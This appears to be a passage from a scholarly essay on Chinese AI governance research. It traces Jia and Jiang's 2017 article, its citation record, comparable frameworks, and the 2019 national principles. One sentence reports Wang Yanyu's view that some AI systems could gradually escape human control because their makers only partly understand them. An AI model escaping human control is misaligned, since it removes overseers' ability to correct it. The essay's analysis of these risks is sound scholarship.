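Jia wrote with Jiang Yuhao again in 2025, together with Dai Mingjie and Zhang Xian. Most of their *IPP Quarterly* essay dates from December 2024, shortly before DeepSeek became famous. They began with technology, as the title of the 2017 article does, and specifically the scaling law, the observation that models improve predictably as developers increase their size, data and computing power. Training the first Transformer, the design behind today's language models, cost about $900 in 2017, while training Google's Gemini Ultra cost about $191 million in 2023.

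The press was reporting at the time that the newest models were falling short of their makers' hopes. The four authors described several possible ways forward and did not conclude that scaling had ended. Their examples included OpenAI's o1, which does more of its computing while answering a question, and Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, which combines a language model with a system of formal rules. So they argued that if nobody knows which method will win, a country should support many of them, and they thought the United States did this better than China.

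The essay treats China falling behind as the main danger. It criticizes a habit of "heavy regulation", in which officials write rules before an industry exists. It counts nearly 30 regulatory measures from ministries and local governments in the last four months of 2023, most of them too vague to settle a real dispute but strict enough to worry companies. It calls for regulation that puts development first, public support for shared data and computing, and looser controls on the internet.

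This is in tension with Jia's policy brief from the year before, which welcomed early requirements as a way to gain experience. Both texts favour rules that people can use, so they do not flatly contradict each other, but they differ on when to regulate. The brief gives a regulator reason to start before the risks are clear, and the essay warns against doing so. Four authors were involved, so it is hard to say how much of the change was Jia's own. The texts also had different readers, as the brief advised on carrying out a safety document and the essay argued for innovation.

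### The Shenzhen lecture of June 2026

On 16 June 2026 Jia, by then a professor and vice dean at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, spoke to more than 100 officials and business people in Shenzhen. Shenzhen Daily's *AI's Next Chapter* (2026) is a short, admiring account of the lecture. Jia predicted that more than 70% of programmers were unlikely to lose their jobs to AI, though their work would change. One example was a 63-year-old construction engineer who taught an AI system the rules of the trade, then finished a project in five days that had previously taken seven people with advanced degrees three months. This example is less reassuring than Jia's forecast because it doesn't show what work those seven people would do instead.

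Jia also told the audience not to expect the benefits to arrive on their own. After electric motors replaced steam engines, factories took nearly 40 years to reorganise and gain the full advantage. On this view, policy includes changing how organisations work as well as restraining the technology.

The risks that Shenzhen Daily reported were about jobs, copyright and market concentration in a few companies, and did not include frontier risk. Jia contrasted light regulation in the United States with China's proposal to develop AI as an international public good, and suggested that open-source work might be more sustainable than closed models and ever more computing power. If other countries come to rely on open Chinese models, they will face the 2022 article's question of whose rules apply when a model crosses a border. They will also have to decide whether to trust safety assessments made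 in China or carry out their own.

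## How other Chinese scholars cited and used the article

No dated citation count for Jia and Jiang's article is available, and there is no confirmed citation of it by another scholar. CNKI, the main database of Chinese academic journals, could provide a count. But a count alone would not show whether later authors borrowed a definition, adopted the three questions or only cited the article in passing.

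Four Chinese papers on related subjects do not list Jia and Jiang's article in their references. Wang Yanyu (2020), a historian of science at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, listed 52 references in *人工智能风险研究* ("AI risk research"). Lai Xianjin (2022), of the Central Party School, listed 12 in *人工智能治理研究的发展态势与展望* ("Trends and prospects in AI governance research"). Mei Lirun (2023), of Wuhan University, listed 34 in *人工智能企业的权力生产及其政治影响*, on the power of AI companies. Zhang Hui, Zeng Xiong and Liu Peng (张辉, 曾雄 and 刘鹏) listed 22 in their 2023 article on AI governance.

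This is a very small sample. Even if one in ten papers on AI governance cited the article, which would make it famous, there would be about a two-in-three chance that none of four randomly chosen papers cited it.

Most surprisingly, Zhang Hui and two co-authors did not cite the article. Zhang and Zeng both held posts at Tsinghua, where Jia took a doctorate, and they cited Xue Lan, Jia's co-author, on modernising the state. For algorithm governance they cited an article on how companies use big data productively, although Jia had published on algorithm governance in 2019. They also complained that scholars approached AI governance from a single discipline, or one component at a time, and that the field had no overall framework. Jia and Jiang's title suggests that their article offers something like that. Zhang and colleagues may not have known the article, or may not have considered its three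 questions a framework.

### The growth of Chinese research on AI governance

Jia and Jiang published just before Chinese scholars began writing about AI governance in large numbers. Lai measured this growth with bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications. On 29 May 2022, Lai searched CNKI for papers in leading journals whose topic included "artificial intelligence" together with the Chinese for "governance", "government", "policy", "law" or "public". Lai also ran the equivalent English search in Web of Science, an international database, and excluded papers published after 2021 from both searches.

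| | Chinese papers | English papers |
|---|---|---|
| Total found | 2,824 | 3,549 |
| Sharp growth began | 2018 | 2017 |
| Published in 2021 | 692 | 1,329 |

The Chinese total levelled off after 2020 while the English one kept rising. Lai suggested that some Chinese scholars had switched to publishing in English, which universities reward, and that domestic research had not kept up with the technology's use.

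Lai used CiteSpace to find the main themes. The program groups keywords that often appear in the same papers and identifies "burst" words, whose use rises suddenly. Apart from the technical groups, the main themes in the Chinese papers were governance through technology, data governance and public participation. Those in the English papers were decision-making, resource allocation, law, data governance and risk factors. In 2021 the new burst words in the Chinese papers were policy tools, risk and government services.

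The totals probably overstate the amount of work on governance. "Robot" was the second most common Chinese keyword, "path planning" appeared 32 times, and an agricultural engineering journal was among the five that published the most. One cause may be the search term 法 (law), which also appears in the Chinese words for "method" and "algorithm", so a paper on steering a farm robot could count as research on AI and law. The broad search is less likely to explain the growth, because it was too broad in 2016 as well as in 2021.

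Lai's study does not show how important the 2017 article was, because Lai ranked keywords, institutions and journals rather than individual works. The article is almost certainly among the 2,824 papers, since its title contains both "artificial intelligence" and "governance" and it appeared in a leading journal. Measuring its influence would require collecting the reference lists of all those papers and identifying the works they had in common.

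The boom could have made scholars less likely to cite the article over time. In early 2018 a scholar new to the subject had few Chinese articles to cite, which favoured Jia and Jiang. By 2023 there were far more. Mei drew on about a dozen Chinese articles about AI and algorithms from 2018 and 2019 alone, and had no need to go back to 2017.

### Similar words and similar frameworks

Some later writing resembles the 2017 article, judging only by the article's title. The phrase "AI governance" is poor evidence of borrowing, because Chen Weiguang defined it in another journal the same month. A Chinese scholar could also easily have picked up the term from English. Wang Yanyu's reference list, for example, begins with *AI Governance: A Research Agenda*, which Allan Dafoe wrote at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2018.

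Chinese scholars have proposed many three-part structures, though such a structure is still more distinctive than a phrase. Zhang Hui and colleagues divided AI governance into ideas, system and capability, which cover why to govern, how to govern and whether a state is able to. Hu Dengfeng, Wu Hao and Wang Jiayi (2025) used technology, institutions and values in *人工智能时代政府适应性治理研究* ("Adaptive governance by government in the age of AI"). In *中国人工智能治理政策的结构特征与优化路径*, a paper on the structure of Chinese AI policy, Liu Xiaoxiao and Yang Guoliang (2025) sorted government documents by who governs, which issues they deal with and which tools they use. *人工智能的伦理风险及其治理* ("Ethical risk of AI and its governance"), published in a Beihang University journal, traces ethical risks to algorithms, data and applications.

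| Work | Three parts | Subject divided |
|---|---|---|
| Jia and Jiang | technical logic, risks and challenges, policy choices | AI governance |
| Zhang Hui and colleagues | ideas, system, capability | AI governance within the modernisation of the state |
| Hu and colleagues | technology, institutions, values | how government adapts to AI |
| Liu and Yang | governing bodies, issues, tools | AI policy documents |
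| Beihang article | algorithms, data, applications | ethical risk |

Hu and colleagues come closest to the questions in the 2017 article. They first discussed technology and its dangers, warning that control of algorithms and data could produce a "technological Leviathan", an overly powerful force like the state in Thomas Hobbes's book. They then turned to policy, calling for flexible legislation and less rigid bureaucracy. But their third part covers values such as fairness and transparency, and their main concern is how government itself should change. Someone could develop a scheme like this without knowing Jia and Jiang's work.

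Zhang Hui and colleagues' approach resembles Jia's later work, but the resemblance is just as inconclusive. They sorted AI uses by how likely harm is and how severe it would be. Medical assistance scored high on both, so they wanted regulators to deal with it first. Self-driving cars, for which they wanted precautions in advance, scored low on likelihood but high on severity. Collecting facial data without consent scored high on likelihood but low on severity, and smart-home devices scored low on both. Jia and Nan Zhang had also started from probability and severity in 2021, but this is the standard way to analyse risk in many fields.

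### Work on the same problems

Mei's article on AI companies follows the order of Jia and Jiang's title, from technology to risk to public policy. In Mei's view, data and algorithms have become sources of power, and a few large companies have better access to both than governments do. These companies gain more power when the state relies on them to help run public services. Mei fears that the companies could become centres of power alongside the state, and that nobody would be held responsible for mistakes.

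The welfare office illustrates the second danger. A woman who is wrongly refused welfare complains to the officials, who blame the program. The company replies that the program learned its own rules and that nobody can explain the decision. Mei saw a problem with punishing one of them anyway, because officials might then avoid new technology and companies might avoid government work.

Mei proposed that companies file an algorithm's core design and key code with the state and test the algorithm on a small scale first. Officials would inspect at random, and each supplier's running score would determine how much government work it received. Filing the code would achieve as little in the welfare case as publishing it. Random inspections are more promising because they could catch a company that quietly altered its program after approval, or a program that had changed as it learned, if inspectors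 compared results between districts.

Wang Yanyu gave more attention to the second question in the 2017 article, and wanted AI risk to become a field of its own. Wang divided the risks into those caused by a system's technical design, by accidental or deliberate misuse, and by poor management, such as putting an immature product into service. The technical group included systems that gradually escape human control because their makers only partly understand how they work. Under this scheme, a regulator could deal with bad management without much technical knowledge.

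Wang was also more worried about advanced AI than Jia and Nan Zhang were a year later. Wang thought AI researchers were ultimately trying to build systems that act, grow and improve by themselves, and that such systems would probably appear eventually. Joseph Redmon, who created the image-recognition program YOLO, had left the field over its military uses and its effects on privacy, but Wang believed most researchers would not give up their work on ethical grounds. This is a reasonable guess about people's motives, but it doesn't show when such systems might arrive or how dangerous they would be.

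Wang drew from this a stricter policy than the soft governance that Jia and Xue Lan examined in 2021. More than 70 sets of ethical rules for AI already existed, but Wang complained that people treated them as encouragement rather than obligations. Most contained few practical details and no penalties. Wang wanted clear limits on dangerous research, backed by fines, loss of funding and criminal prosecution. The proposal addresses the weakness of voluntary promises, but it depends on officials recognising dangerous research early. Wang conceded that it is often hard to judge whether or how a new AI technology will do harm.

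### The 2019 principles and influence on policy

The article's influence on policy is harder to establish than its citations, because official documents seldom name their academic sources. The national AI plan may have influenced the article, but not the reverse, because the plan came first.

The national governance principles of June 2019 are a better candidate, since they came out 20 months after the article. A committee of experts under the Ministry of Science and Technology issued them, with a subtitle about developing responsible AI. The eight principles are harmony and friendliness, fairness and justice, inclusion and sharing, respect for privacy, safety and controllability, shared responsibility, open cooperation, and agile governance.

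No known document links these principles to the 2017 article, and two of them have more obvious sources. Safety and controllability were already in the July 2017 plan. Agile governance was a special interest of Xue Lan, who chaired the committee, and Jia took it up only later.

The committee could still have known Jia and Jiang's work. Officials read *Chinese Public Administration*, and Xue belonged to the Tsinghua school where Jia had studied. But even if Xue knew Jia, that would not show that Jia's work shaped the principles Xue helped to write. Better evidence would be a drafter's account of the committee's reading, or an unusual phrase that appeared first in the article and then in the principles.

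Zhang Hui and colleagues described the eight principles as a consensus, more inclusive and balanced than those of other countries, but offered no survey or record of consultation to support this. They then condensed the principles into four aims of their own: technical safety, citizens' dignity and equality, economic growth, and sustainable development. They treated safety as the minimum and wanted government to remove rules that held the industry back once it was secure. They applied the term "agile governance" mainly to the way people with different values reach agreement, whereas Xue and Jia used it to mean revising rules.

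Liu and Yang analysed how plans, laws, standards and statements of principle from 2017 to 2024 dealt with data, algorithms and computing power. They found that binding law had become the main tool and that softer measures were underused. They also found that government had concentrated on the early stages of AI governance and neglected the later ones. They recommended correcting both imbalances and giving the people and organisations that use AI a larger part in governing it.
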